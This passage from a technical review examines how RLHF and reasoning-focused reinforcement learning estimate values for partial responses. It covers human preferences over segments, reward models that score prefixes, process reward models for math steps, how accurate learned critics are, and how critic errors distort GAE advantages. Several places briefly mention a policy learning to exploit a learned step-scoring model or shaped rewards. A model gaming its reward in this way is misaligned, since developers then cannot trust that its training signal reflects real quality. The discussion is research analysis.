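| Expected score, if it gets the arithmetic right 95% of the time | 4 | 5.4 | B |
| Points already lost against the best possible answer | 2 | 0 | B |

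The critic has to predict the expected score, which a rater can't tell from the text alone, because the ranking changes once the policy gets the arithmetic right more than five times in six. GPT-5 had the same difficulty when Shan and colleagues asked it to predict a weaker model's success.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give precise versions of the first and last readings. Their subject is segments, which are stretches of behavior cut from a longer episode. A segment's partial return is the reward collected during it. Its regret is the amount by which it falls short of the best possible behavior. If transitions are deterministic, as they are in text,

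$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left[\text{partial return} + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right]$$

where $V^*$ is the value under the best possible policy. In the example, $V^*$ is 6 at the prompt and 4 after opening A, so A has a regret of 2.

In RLHF, leaving aside the KL penalty, the reward arrives only at the end. Every unfinished response therefore has a partial return of zero, and a rater who judged only by partial return would call any two prefixes equal. For complete responses to the same prompt, partial return and regret always give the same ranking. Both responses start from the same $V^*$ and no reward comes after the end, so the response with the higher reward also has the lower regret. This makes questions about complete responses much less ambiguous, which is a good reason to ask people about them.

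### What people go by when they judge a segment

Most earlier work on learning rewards from preferences assumed that people judge segments by partial return. Knox and colleagues doubt this and give the example of two cars near a brick wall. One is speeding toward the wall but hasn't hit it yet, while the other has just escaped with a scrape. Partial return favors the first car because its crash comes after the segment ends, whereas regret favors the second.

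The researchers tested the two accounts on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The subjects first learned to drive a delivery van around a grid, where most moves cost a dollar or two, reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50. Each subject then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short segments. After removing subjects who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

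Regret predicted these preferences better than partial return did. Cross-entropy loss, which is lower the more probability a model gives to the choices people actually made, was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for always predicting even odds. Regret gave people's actual choices a probability of roughly 57 percent and partial return roughly 54 percent, so both left most of the variation unexplained. But among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the segment that had improved the van's prospects more.

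So people look ahead when they judge part of an episode, at least in a small world whose rules they have learned and whose destination they can see. A reader of half an answer has neither advantage. Even a rater who judged perfectly by regret would be measuring something different from what the critic estimates. In the loan example, that rater would prefer opening B even if the policy would ruin it half the time.

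A developer can try to tell raters which question to answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this on the same delivery task in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Showing people each segment's partial return or regret moved their preferences toward the displayed measure, without any instruction to use it. Such displays require the true reward, which developers don't have. Training people to calculate one of the measures also worked, with ten subjects in each group.

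The training transferred less well to a new task with a spaceship and different rewards. People trained on partial return still followed it, but those trained on regret followed regret no better than untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since regret is harder to work out. Changing only the wording of the question helped in only some settings. The study didn't try to teach anyone to predict what a particular imperfect policy would do next, which labeling values would require.

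*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) points out that a segment's regret is the sum of the negated advantages of its actions, where each advantage is measured against the best possible policy. If people judge by regret, a model fitted to their preferences may therefore learn these advantages, even if the developer calls them rewards.

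For chatbots, the paper treats each whole reply as one action in a conversation. On this reading, the reward model's score measures how far a reply falls short of the best possible reply at that point, taking the rest of the conversation into account. This changes the interpretation of the score but not the developer's code. The paper doesn't test this reading on language models, since its experiments used simulated preferences in grid worlds. The shortfall is a kind of advantage, but PPO needs a different one, which belongs to a single token and compares it with the current policy's average choice.

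The 2023 paper describes a practical risk in learning scores for pieces of text and adding them up. Comparisons between segments of equal length determine only the differences between scores, so adding 0.1 to the score of every step leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. But it gives a 20-step response two extra points and a 10-step response only one. In simulations by Knox and colleagues, such offsets could make an agent avoid finishing its task or rush to finish it.

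### Reward models' scores for prefixes

Some methods nevertheless score prefixes with an ordinary reward model. *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examines this practice in methods that leave the language model frozen and use the reward model to steer its choice of each token. Most of the paper's experiments used rewards based on preferences, so this evidence is closer to RLHF than the mathematics results are.

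They prove that such a reward model can give any score whatever to a prefix. The reason is visible in the training loss. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, it is

$$-\log \sigma\left(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. Only the scores of complete responses appear. A model that gave every prefix a score of 0 and every complete response the right score would have the lowest possible loss, and it would be useless for steering.

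The theorem describes what the loss permits, which may be far from what a trained network does. A network uses the same parameters for prefixes and complete texts, so its prefix scores are likely to carry some information. The experiments suggest that they do. A different reward model, trained on complete texts, scored 100 outputs from each method:

| Method | Reddit summaries | UltraFeedback instructions |
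|---|---|---|
| Sampling without guidance | −0.11 | −0.18 |
| Guidance from a reward model trained on complete texts | 1.57 | 0.01 |
| Guidance from a reward model also trained on prefixes | 2.06 | 0.21 |

Both guided methods in the table chose the highest-scoring token at each step. On the summaries, the supposedly arbitrary scores produced most of the improvement, and training on prefixes added about 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.3. In a test on English-to-German translation, however, guidance from complete-text scores seemed harmful. It lowered the quality score from 31.7 to 29.4, while prefix training raised it to 33.2, but the standard errors were about 3.5.

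Rashid and colleagues needed labels for prefixes in order to train on them. They say that people find it hard to compare partial texts because the texts are incomplete, and that most preference datasets contain no such comparisons. They offer no data on the difficulty. They copied the labels from the complete texts instead. If a rater preferred one response to another, the method treats the first 10 tokens of the preferred response as better than the first 10 tokens of the other, and does the same at other lengths.

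A good opening gets a losing label whenever a bad ending spoils the response, but these errors average out. The 2024 paper proves that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the scores of two prefixes show how often a complete response that starts with the first would beat one that starts with the second. The model thus learns something close to an expected result. That result is averaged over the continuations in the preference dataset, though, which may come from quite different models than the current policy.

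The same group later criticized this repair. In the 2025 paper, Rashid and colleagues describe a dataset in which one prefix begins the best response and two poor ones, while another begins a decent response. The best response beats the decent one, and the decent one beats both poor ones. The first prefix therefore wins only one of three comparisons, so the model ranks it below the second, even though it can lead to the best response. They criticize averaging the scores of sampled continuations for the same reason, and propose scoring each prefix by its best completion.

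That is a sensible goal when searching for the best completion, but it is the wrong target for a critic, because the policy gradient compares each token with what the current policy achieves on average. In the loan example, if a critic valued opening B at 6, the policy's reward would fall 12 points short of that value half the time.

### Step labels in mathematics

The case for human labels is strongest when raters judge only whether each step is correct, not how much the prefix is worth. They can check a step without predicting the rest of the text, and the label doesn't depend on how the rest happens to turn out. The label also stays true as the policy improves, whereas the value of the same prefix changes. Researchers call a network trained on such labels a process reward model, and one trained to predict whether the final answer will be right an outcome reward model.

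*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback at DeepMind, using a 70-billion-parameter language model and the grade-school problems in GSM8K. The outcome model needed no raters. For the process model, raters saw the problem, a reference solution and a solution written by the language model, and marked the first step with a major mistake. The steps before it counted as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect. After cleaning, this gave 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions.

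The researchers then used the reward models to choose among 96 solutions to each test problem, and in some runs also to choose the text on which the policy trained. For each system, two raters checked 200 solutions that had reached the right answer:

| System | Wrong final answer (%) | Both raters found a mistake (%) | At least one did (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by RL on final answers only, most common answer chosen | 23.5 | 7.9 | 31.7 |
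| Trained on written solutions, most common answer chosen | 22.3 | 4.8 | 18.0 |
| The same, outcome model chooses | 14.8 | 0.6 | 8.3 |
| The same, process model chooses | 14.1 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| Further RL with the outcome model | 12.7 | 0.0 | 6.8 |
| Further RL with the process model | 12.9 | 0.5 | 7.1 |

Either kind of reward model greatly reduced both sorts of error. The human labels added little over outcomes, and the small differences between the last two rows could easily be due to chance. The process model also started as a copy of the outcome model, so its results don't come from step labels alone.

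The last two columns also give a rare measurement of how well people agree about reasoning. In the first row, the raters gave the same verdict on 76 percent of solutions. Two equally strict raters who flagged solutions at random would have agreed on 68 percent. Cohen's kappa, which rescales agreement so that chance gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1, would be about 0.25. In the fifth row, the raters never flagged the same solution. All these solutions had the right answer, so their mistakes were probably subtle. Agreement on failed solutions may well have been higher. But the problems were at grade-school level and the raters had a reference solution, which should have made agreement easier.

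*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with harder problems and far more labels. Its dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH. Raters knew the final answer but saw no reference solution. They marked steps positive, neutral or negative, stopping at the first negative step in most of the data. To get the most from each label, the researchers mainly showed raters wrong solutions that the current process model had rated highly.

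A version of GPT-4 solved 78.2 percent of 500 test problems when the resulting process model chose among many of its solutions. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from for each, the process model got 72.9 percent right, compared with 63.8 percent for the outcome model and 61.3 percent for picking the most common answer.

The two large reward models had different training data, so Lightman and colleagues ran a controlled comparison with smaller ones. They applied each kind of label to the same solutions, and step labels did better at every dataset size. The labels came from the large process model because human labels would have cost too much. Lightman and colleagues attribute the weaker result at DeepMind to its scale, since in their own data a few step labels did about as well as many outcome labels.

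They attribute the advantage to credit assignment. On hard problems most solutions contain an error somewhere, so learning that another one failed adds little. A label marking the first six steps as right and the seventh as wrong is much more informative. This result is the strongest evidence that people can provide useful information about parts of a solution, but it comes from choosing among finished solutions. The researchers deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so the study doesn't show that the labels would improve a critic or a policy.

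To control quality, they admitted only raters who had matched the researchers' labels on at least 75 percent of 30 test questions. This screening didn't measure how often the admitted raters agreed with one another.

### Correct steps and valuable prefixes

All five steps are correct in the solution from Kazemnejad and colleagues, but the second one decided the outcome. A perfect rater would mark every step correct and miss the second one's importance, so correctness labels can't replace values. The same rater would have caught a wrong sign in that step. Step labels are therefore much better at locating the step that ruins a solution than the one that makes it succeed.

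The labeling rules make some of the difference explicit. *VersaPRM* (2025), which trains a process model for several subjects, accepts a step as good if the approach was logical, even if it turns out to lead in the wrong direction. In early work on PRM800K, raters extended solutions one acceptable step at a time, and the solutions often got stuck in long runs of reasonable statements that made hardly any progress. Each of these steps deserved its label, even though the value of the prefix was presumably not rising.

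Lightman and colleagues' score for a solution also differs from its value. They multiplied the estimated probabilities that the individual steps were correct. Five steps at 0.98 each give 0.90, and twenty give 0.67. The score can only fall as a solution gets longer, but the value often rises because less work remains.

DeepMind's instructions mixed the two ideas by defining a major mistake as either incorrect information or a step after which the correct solution could not be reached "without undoing that step". The second part requires raters to look ahead, but they judge only whether success is still possible, while a critic has to estimate how likely it is.

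On easy problems, the predictions of a model trained only on final answers may be close to human step labels. Uesato and colleagues found that such a model agreed with the raters' step labels 85 percent of the time, but with the final outcomes only 77 percent of the time. They suspect that recognizing correct steps was easier for the network than working out the answer. Some of the gap is expected anyway, because some correct prefixes lead to wrong answers by chance, and even a perfect forecast would disagree with those outcomes. They warn that the finding may not hold outside mathematics, because in mathematics wrong reasoning seldom leads to a right answer.

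If it does hold for critics, a critic trained on outcomes might learn to detect errors without any human labels. But the critic might also learn only to check correctness, and never learn which correct steps matter.

### Agreement on step labels

Asking a more concrete question seems to help people agree. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), raters marked three kinds of error in long answers to factual questions: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text; wrong or unverifiable facts; and missing information. Two people labeled each of 300 examples, and they agreed more on each kind of error than on which of two answers was better. Labeling one answer in detail took about six minutes, roughly as long as comparing all six pairs among four answers. This evidence comes from open-ended text, where RLHF is most useful, but the raters were marking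 faults in finished answers and didn't have to predict how an unfinished one would turn out.

More recent studies mostly use language models to label steps and people to check a sample. *PRO-Step* (2026) does this for a system that answers questions by searching for documents. The researchers labeled 50 attempts themselves and agreed with the labeling model on 84 percent of the steps. In an audit with a frontier model, kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for reasoning, where the question was whether a passage provided useful new information. Reasoning steps made up a tenth of the sample, so the last figure is imprecise, but agreement was lowest on the steps whose contribution is hardest to judge before the answer is known.

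Some disagreement between labels comes from different labeling rules rather than mistakes. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a model to find the first bad step in a written proof, using labels from the proof checker Lean. These labels count a true step as an error if the text hasn't justified it. ProcessBench, a common test for such models, counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects whether the solution is valid. The researchers think this difference explains most of their model's poor results on ProcessBench, though they haven't tested this directly. Automatic checking also produces errors. In one of the paper's examples, a mathematically sound step was labeled incorrect because its translation into Lean named a theorem in the wrong form.

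DeepSeek raised three objections to step-level rewards in its R1 paper. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a policy trained against a learned model that scores steps will learn to exploit it, so the model needs retraining. DeepSeek conceded that process reward models rank finished answers well, as the OpenAI results show, but found their benefit during large-scale training too small to justify the extra computation.

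The agreement figures support the second objection for reasoning in ordinary language, but less so for steps with a definite result. The first objection is more serious outside mathematics. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that when a model acts as an agent, a single action often isn't clearly right or wrong, so developers estimate its quality from the eventual outcome, which again means predicting returns. The paper also raises the third objection, because a learned judge of steps brings back opportunities for gaming that checkable rewards had removed.

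The objection about exploitation applies when the step scores are part of the reward. A developer could avoid it by giving the scores to the critic as extra information and using the critic's predictions only as baselines. To keep those baselines independent of later tokens, the scores would have to come from a model that reads only the prefix. Raters who see the whole solution, as DeepMind's did, may judge an early step partly by what followed it.

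## How far learned values are from the true ones

Three studies have compared critics' predictions with values estimated by sampling continuations. All three used rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so an error of 0.1 means that the estimate put the policy's chance of success ten percentage points too high or too low.

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested PPO's critic while it trained alongside a policy on MATH. Chen and colleagues built the State Value Estimation Benchmark, which compares ways of estimating the values of a frozen policy. Shan and colleagues trained critics of five sizes to predict the values of another frozen policy. The set-ups differ in ways that affect the results:

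| | PPO's critic on MATH | State Value Estimation Benchmark | Critic scaling test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 7B, changing | 1.5B, frozen | 8B, frozen |
| Critic | 7B | 1.5B | 0.6B to 14B |
| Continuations behind each reference value | 256 | 20 | 16 |
| Responses in the group average used for comparison | 8 | 40 | 8 |

### The errors of PPO's critic

On MATH, the critic's predictions were off by 0.11 on average. The baselines that GRPO and RLOO would have used were off by 0.15 and 0.18, while VinePPO's averages of nine continuations were off by 0.03. Much of the error for GRPO and RLOO arises because they use one number for the whole response, while the value changes as the response progresses.

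The difference between GRPO and RLOO is mostly an artifact of GRPO including the response's own reward in its average. Late in a response, the value is usually close to that reward, so including it moves an average of eight rewards about one eighth of the way toward the true value. That would reduce RLOO's error of 0.18 to about 0.16. It doesn't make GRPO's baseline more useful, because it also shrinks every advantage by one eighth.

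The critic's errors were also systematic. It often gave high values to prefixes from which the policy nearly always failed, and low values to those from which the policy nearly always succeeded. Estimates from continuation sampling, by contrast, scattered evenly around the true values.

Kazemnejad and colleagues also counted a prediction as correct if it came within 0.05 of the reference. By this measure, the critic's accuracy gradually rose to 65 percent, while that of continuation sampling stayed between 70 and 90 percent. Most of the prefixes must have been easy cases, with values near 0 or 1. If the policy had even odds of success, the closest averages that nine continuations could give would be 4/9 and 5/9. Both are 0.056 away from the true value, so neither would count as correct, and the average error would be 0.14 instead of 0.03. On the same prefixes, the critic's average error was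 nearly four times that of nine continuations.

The critic's error grew as solutions progressed, while the error of continuation sampling shrank. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the critic had memorized the early steps, which resemble its training data, and generalized poorly to the more varied later ones. A simpler explanation is that the critic had mainly learned how hard each problem was. Such a critic would be accurate at the prompt and become less accurate as the true value moved toward 0 or 1.

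Under either explanation, the pattern fits poorly with the theory that critics fail because valuing a prefix takes too much computation for a single pass. If that theory were right, late prefixes should be the easiest to value.

### Does a critic beat the group average?

The benchmark results look less favorable to critics. Chen and colleagues took about 5,000 prefixes from solutions to about 1,000 mathematics problems and trained a critic on responses generated in advance. On held-out data, the critic's average error was 0.161 with λ = 1 and 0.169 with λ = 0.95. Using the average reward of 40 responses for every prefix gave an error of 0.164, so the critic did not really improve on that average.

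Chen and colleagues found that the difference between the critic's predictions and the group average clustered tightly around zero in all five of their subject areas: number-heavy mathematics, general mathematics, science, general questions and programming. They describe this as the critic collapsing to the group average.

The critic partly succeeded. It isn't given the group's rewards, so to match their average it has to estimate from the text how hard the problem is for this particular policy. But it apparently failed to learn how the chance of success changes as the solution progresses. The critics in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* had the same weakness.

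The critic clearly beat the group average on MATH but only matched it on the benchmark, partly because the groups differed in size. Venkatraman and colleagues calculate that, with even odds of success, a baseline from the other seven responses in a group of eight has a standard error of 0.19. An average of 40 responses has a standard error of 0.08. A critic that estimated each problem's difficulty exactly, but captured nothing else, would have a clear advantage over the small group's average but little over the large one's. The same kind of critic could therefore have produced both results.

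Familiarity with the problems probably also helped. The MATH training run went through the dataset several times, so the critic had usually trained on earlier responses to the same problems. The critic also did better on the benchmark when Chen and colleagues tested it on its own training data. Its error with λ = 1 fell to 0.152, and with a 3-billion-parameter policy it beat the group average by 0.013 to 0.021 in all five subject areas. Some of this gain may come from memorized outcomes.

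The other differences explain less:

- **Frozen or changing policy.** A frozen policy should make the critic's task easier, because its target stays still. That can't explain why the critic did relatively worse on the benchmark.
- **Model size.** The critic on MATH was nearly five times as large, but the scaling test found little benefit from larger critics. That test kept the policy at 8 billion parameters, so the values of larger policies might still be easier to predict.
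- **Choice of problems.** The benchmark includes only problems that the policy solved between 10 and 80 percent of the time. This excludes many prefixes with values near 0 or 1 and helps explain why errors were higher than on MATH for critics and group averages alike.

Even within the benchmark, error depends heavily on the policy and subject. Across nine further models, the group average's error ranged from 0.108 to 0.226. A critic's error therefore means little unless it is compared with a simple baseline's error on the same prefixes.

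Venkatraman and colleagues trained policies with TETHER, their mixture of critic and group average. During training, the fitted weight on the critic rose from zero in all four tasks, so the critic was adding information. This doesn't show that the critic's estimates tracked progress within a response. The group average came from only four or eight responses, which made it a noisy estimate of each problem's difficulty. A critic that gave only the exact difficulty should therefore have received all the weight.

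### Noise in the reference values

The reference values are themselves estimates. For a prefix with value $p$, an average of $n$ continuations has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and its average absolute error is about 0.8 times that. At even odds, this gives

$$0.8 \times \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{0.4}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 20 continuations, as in the benchmark, the reference value has an average error of 0.09, so a perfect critic tested on such prefixes would appear to have an error of 0.09. With 256 continuations, the reference's average error is 0.025, which is small compared with the 0.11 measured for PPO's critic.

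The noise was smaller in practice because most prefixes in the benchmark were not at even odds. We can estimate it from the error of a single continuation, which Chen and colleagues also measured. This error averages $2p(1-p)$, which would be 0.5 at even odds. It was 0.194 for number-heavy problems and a 1.5-billion-parameter policy tuned to follow instructions. The average of $p(1-p)$ was therefore about 0.097, and the average error of the reference was at most $\sqrt{0.097/20}$, or about 0.07.

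Noise of this size can't explain the tie between the critic and the group average. The squares of independent errors roughly add, so removing the 0.07 of noise from the measured errors leaves about 0.145 for the critic and 0.148 for the group average. The gap hardly changes, and both estimates remain far from the true values.

The benchmark also shows that average error doesn't fully predict how useful an estimate is. With the 3-billion-parameter policy, estimates from a single continuation had a larger average error than the critic's in every subject area, for example 0.223 compared with 0.159 on number-heavy problems. Yet VinePPO with one continuation per prefix beat PPO with a critic on MATH. An estimate from a single continuation is noisy, but it reflects the most recent text in the prefix.

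### High explained variance and poor rankings

Kazemnejad and colleagues checked whether they had simply trained their critic badly. They used explained variance, a common measure of a critic's quality:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (v_i - \hat v_i)^2}{\sum_i (v_i - \bar v)^2}$$

Here $v_i$ is the reference value of a prefix, $\hat v_i$ is the critic's prediction and $\bar v$ is the average of the reference values. A perfect critic scores 1, and one that always predicts $\bar v$ scores 0. PPO's critic scored between 0.7 and 0.9, which they took as a sign of healthy training.

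In a harder test, they sampled five possible next steps from a shared prefix and checked whether the critic gave its highest prediction to the step with the highest reference value. Guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time. The critic stayed near that level for most of training and improved only slightly toward the end, while continuation sampling picked the best step with high accuracy throughout.

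How can a critic explain most of the variance in values and still be so bad at choosing between steps? The likely answer is that most of the variance comes from differences between problems. Suppose that half the problems are easy, with a value of 0.9 at the prompt, and half are hard, with a value of 0.1. In each response, one step then raises or lowers the value by 0.1, with equal probability. A critic that has learned only which problems are easy predicts 0.9 or 0.1 at every prefix. After the decisive step, it would get these results:

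| Problem and step | True value | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, good step | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Easy, bad step | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Hard, good step | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Hard, bad step | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The average squared error is 0.01, while the variance of the true values is 0.17, so the explained variance is $1 - 0.01/0.17 = 0.94$. The average absolute error is 0.1, close to the 0.11 measured on MATH. Yet the critic assigns the same value to a good step and a bad step, so choosing between them by value is no better than chance.

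The explained variance on MATH covers all problems together, so it doesn't show how much came from differences between problems. But this explanation also fits the growing error later in solutions and the collapse toward the group average on the benchmark. Calculating explained variance separately for each problem or each response could test it directly.

Papers also differ in how they calculate explained variance. Venkatraman and colleagues use observed rewards instead of reference values, which makes a perfect score impossible unless every outcome is certain. If half the prefixes had a value of 0.2 and half 0.8, the variance would be 0.25 for the rewards and 0.09 for the true values. A perfect critic would then score 0.36 against rewards but 1 against true values. A low score against observed rewards may therefore be due more to chance in the outcomes than to a bad critic.

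Shan and colleagues ran a similar ranking test on 1,024 problems, using 32 continuations to find the value of each candidate. They compared an ordinary critic with their generative critic. The figures are the percentages of cases in which each critic picked the best candidate:

| Candidates | Guessing | Ordinary critic | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0 | 60.4 | 71.1 |
| 4 | 25.0 | 38.8 | 49.2 |
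| 8 | 12.5 | 20.4 | 33.2 |

The ordinary critic beat random guessing by a statistically significant margin at every number of candidates, so critics can learn a little about which continuation is better. This critic had an easier task than the one on MATH because it had trained on a frozen policy. The pieces of text were probably longer too. Shan and colleagues used segments averaging about 120 tokens, whereas Kazemnejad and colleagues tried to split any step longer than 100 characters. A longer piece of text is more likely to change the chance of success, which makes the best candidate easier to recognize.

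Both ranking tests probably make critics look somewhat worse than they are. If two candidates with close to even odds of success differ in value by 0.05, references based on 32 continuations will misorder them about a third of the time, and references based on 256 will do so about one time in eight. If most steps barely matter, many of the wrong choices also do the policy almost no harm, but the accuracy figures count them as full mistakes. Noise in the references can't fully explain the ordinary critic's errors, because the generative critic did much better on the same candidates.

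### Larger critics

To test whether critics fail because they are too small, Shan and colleagues trained ordinary critics with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters to predict the values of the same frozen policy, Qwen3-8B-Base. They tuned the learning rate and the amount of training for each size and repeated every set-up with ten random seeds. The test set had 14,190 prefixes from 1,024 mathematics problems.

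Average errors were very similar at all five sizes, even though the largest critic had more than 20 times as many parameters as the smallest. Results varied sharply between seeds at every size. Generative critics had lower errors throughout, improved steadily with size and varied much less between seeds.

In a related test on the same kind of problems, an ordinary critic had a mean squared error of 0.067, of which noise in the 16-continuation references could account for at most 0.016. The critic's root mean squared error was therefore between 0.23 and 0.26. This measure gives extra weight to large mistakes, so it isn't comparable with the 0.11 average on MATH.

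The generative critic's error on that test was 0.053, so noise in the references can't have stopped the ordinary critics from improving. A shortage of outcomes to learn from probably didn't stop them either, since the generative critics trained for no more reinforcement-learning steps than the ordinary ones. The generative critics were first trained to imitate GPT-5's assessments, but a version without this stage still reached an error of 0.056.

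Shan and colleagues conclude that ordinary critics lack the sequential computation the task requires, as complexity theory suggests. This is consistent with the lack of improvement with size, but less so with the variation between seeds. If the architecture alone set the limit, ten critics of the same size should have about the same error. The large differences between them suggest that training often fails to find the best solution the network could represent. Generative critics may therefore do better partly because they are easier to train. For example, they keep the original model's output layer, while an ordinary critic has to learn a new one.

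The ordinary critic also did poorly on some unfamiliar problems. Its mean squared error on MATH-500 was 0.131, about twice its error on the kind of problems it was trained on, even though MATH-500 is easier for the policy. Its error on the much harder AIME 2024 was only 0.052, but this is probably due more to the difficulty of the problems than to the quality of the critic. If the policy nearly always fails, a critic can get a low error by predicting values close to zero.

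### Critics trained on human-preference rewards

All these measurements used problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and science, with some general questions, puzzles and programming. No comparable measurement seems to exist for a critic that predicts the scores of a reward model trained on human preferences.

Ahmadian and colleagues' RLHF experiments indirectly suggest that the critic was poor, perhaps even at predicting the average score for each prompt, something the critics in mathematics seem to have learned to do fairly well. The experiments don't show how far the critic's predictions were from the true values.

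Compute is unlikely to be the obstacle. Checking a 200-token chat response at ten points, with 256 continuations from each, would require generating about 256,000 tokens. The same check on a 2,000-token mathematical solution would require ten times as many. If the scores from a given prefix had a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of each reference value would be about 0.06.

Such a study should not rely on explained variance across prompts. A reward model learns only from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 points to the score of every response to one prompt would leave its training loss unchanged. Its scores may therefore differ between prompts for reasons unrelated to quality. A critic could explain much of the variance by learning these arbitrary differences, without learning anything about which responses, or which parts of them, people would prefer.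 Testing how well the critic ranks several continuations of the same prefix would avoid this problem.

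## How errors in the values damage training

Critics are often inaccurate, but the harm depends on how training uses their predictions. With λ = 1, a wrong prediction only makes the policy gradient noisier, and larger batches average the noise out. With λ below 1, the critic's errors can also shift the gradient's average direction. Larger batches don't remove this shift, so they make the policy follow the wrong direction more consistently.

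### Noise and bias in the advantage

Write the critic's prediction as the true value plus an error, $\hat V(s) = V(s) + e(s)$. Substituting this into the GAE formula with no discounting and collecting the errors gives

$$\hat A_t = \hat A_t^{\text{perfect}} - e(s_t) + (1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{n-1}\lambda^{l-1}\,e(s_{t+l})$$

Here $\hat A_t^{\text{perfect}}$ is the estimate that a perfect critic would give with the same λ, and $n$ is the number of tokens from the current one to the end. The error $e(s_t)$ has no effect on average, by the proof about baselines. That proof doesn't cover the errors in the sum, which belong to later prefixes. At λ = 1, the factor $1-\lambda$ is zero, so the sum disappears.

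Suppose the policy picks between two next tokens with equal probability. Token X leads to a prefix worth 0.6 and token Y to one worth 0.4, so the current prefix is worth 0.5. The critic's predictions are correct except after Y, where it predicts 0.7. With λ = 0, X gets an advantage of +0.1 and Y gets +0.2, so training favors the worse token, and sampling more responses doesn't fix this. With λ = 1, the advantages don't depend on the prediction after Y, and they average +0.1 for X and −0.1 for Y. If the critic's only error were instead a prediction of 0.2 at the current prefix, the averages at λ = 1 would be +0.4 and +0.2, which keeps the correct gap of 0.2 between X and Y.

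When λ is between 0 and 1, the damage depends on how long an error lasts. An error that stays the same over the next $k$ prefixes enters the advantage with weight $1-\lambda^k$. At λ = 0.95, this weight is 5 percent for one prefix, about half for 14 and 99 percent for 100. A critic therefore does much more harm by overrating a whole line of reasoning than by overrating one prefix and recovering at the next. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that PPO's critic made systematic errors on MATH, which are the more harmful kind.

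Noise has a price too. At λ = 1, the average squared size of the advantage estimate at a prefix is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(G_t-\hat V(s_t))^2\mid s_t\right] = \mathrm{Var}(G_t\mid s_t) + e(s_t)^2$$

If the returns have a standard deviation of 1, an error of 0.5 in the value raises the mean squared advantage from 1 to 1.25, and roughly 25 percent more responses would compensate. An error of 2 raises it to 5, which would require about five times as many responses. In the Sudoku experiments of Venkatraman and colleagues, an ordinary critic at λ = 1 produced a worse policy than the group average did, even though the critic's errors could only add noise.

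The guarantee at λ = 1 also fails in the many implementations that average the loss over the tokens of each response before averaging over responses. This divides each token's contribution by the length of its response, which depends on tokens the policy has yet to write, so the baseline's errors no longer cancel. If the critic predicts too low, the update gives every response's probability an extra upward push, which is stronger per token in short responses. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) argue that PPO with λ = 1 may favor short responses whether or not they are correct, and that its sensitivity to the critic's errors grows in proportion to length. Their analysis uses the same kind of averaging, so this effect may be one reason for their warning. Giving every token in the batch the same weight largely fixes the problem.

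### Starting the critic from a reward model

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (March 2025), Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance described a case in which the critic's errors ruined training. ("CoT" is short for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics. A program gave correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong ones −1. The critic started as a copy of a reward model and λ was 0.95, both common choices in RLHF. Accuracy fell as soon as training began, and the responses became much shorter.

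The program that checked the answers did not favor short responses. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that PPO's per-token KL penalty may limit response length, because the penalties add up over a response, but Yuan and colleagues had set the penalty to zero. They therefore plotted the critic's predictions and the advantages by token position. The predictions were low for early prefixes and rose along the response, while the advantages were positive for early tokens and shrank toward the end.

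The GAE formula explains the pattern. A reward model learns only from complete responses, and here it scored short fragments low. If the predicted value rises by 0.01 with every token, each one-step residual is +0.01, and an early token collects the discounted sum of many of them:

$$0.01\times(1+0.95+0.95^2+\dots) = \frac{0.01}{1-0.95} = 0.20$$

With only ten such rises left, the sum is $0.20\times(1-0.95^{10})\approx 0.08$.

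Yuan and colleagues conclude that the policy learns to favor early tokens and therefore writes less, but they skip a step. If the prediction depends only on position, every token that continues the response gets the same +0.20 at a given early prefix, so their effects cancel on average. The bias toward short responses appears only when we compare continuing with stopping.

Suppose that the critic predicts −2 at the prompt and its prediction rises by 0.01 per token, reaching about 0 after 200 tokens. After 50 tokens it predicts −1.5. The policy can stop there with a wrong answer, or write another 150 tokens and be right half the time:

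| Choice after 50 tokens | Average reward | Average advantage, λ = 1 | Average advantage, λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop with a wrong answer | −1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Write 150 more tokens | 0 | +1.5 | +0.2 |

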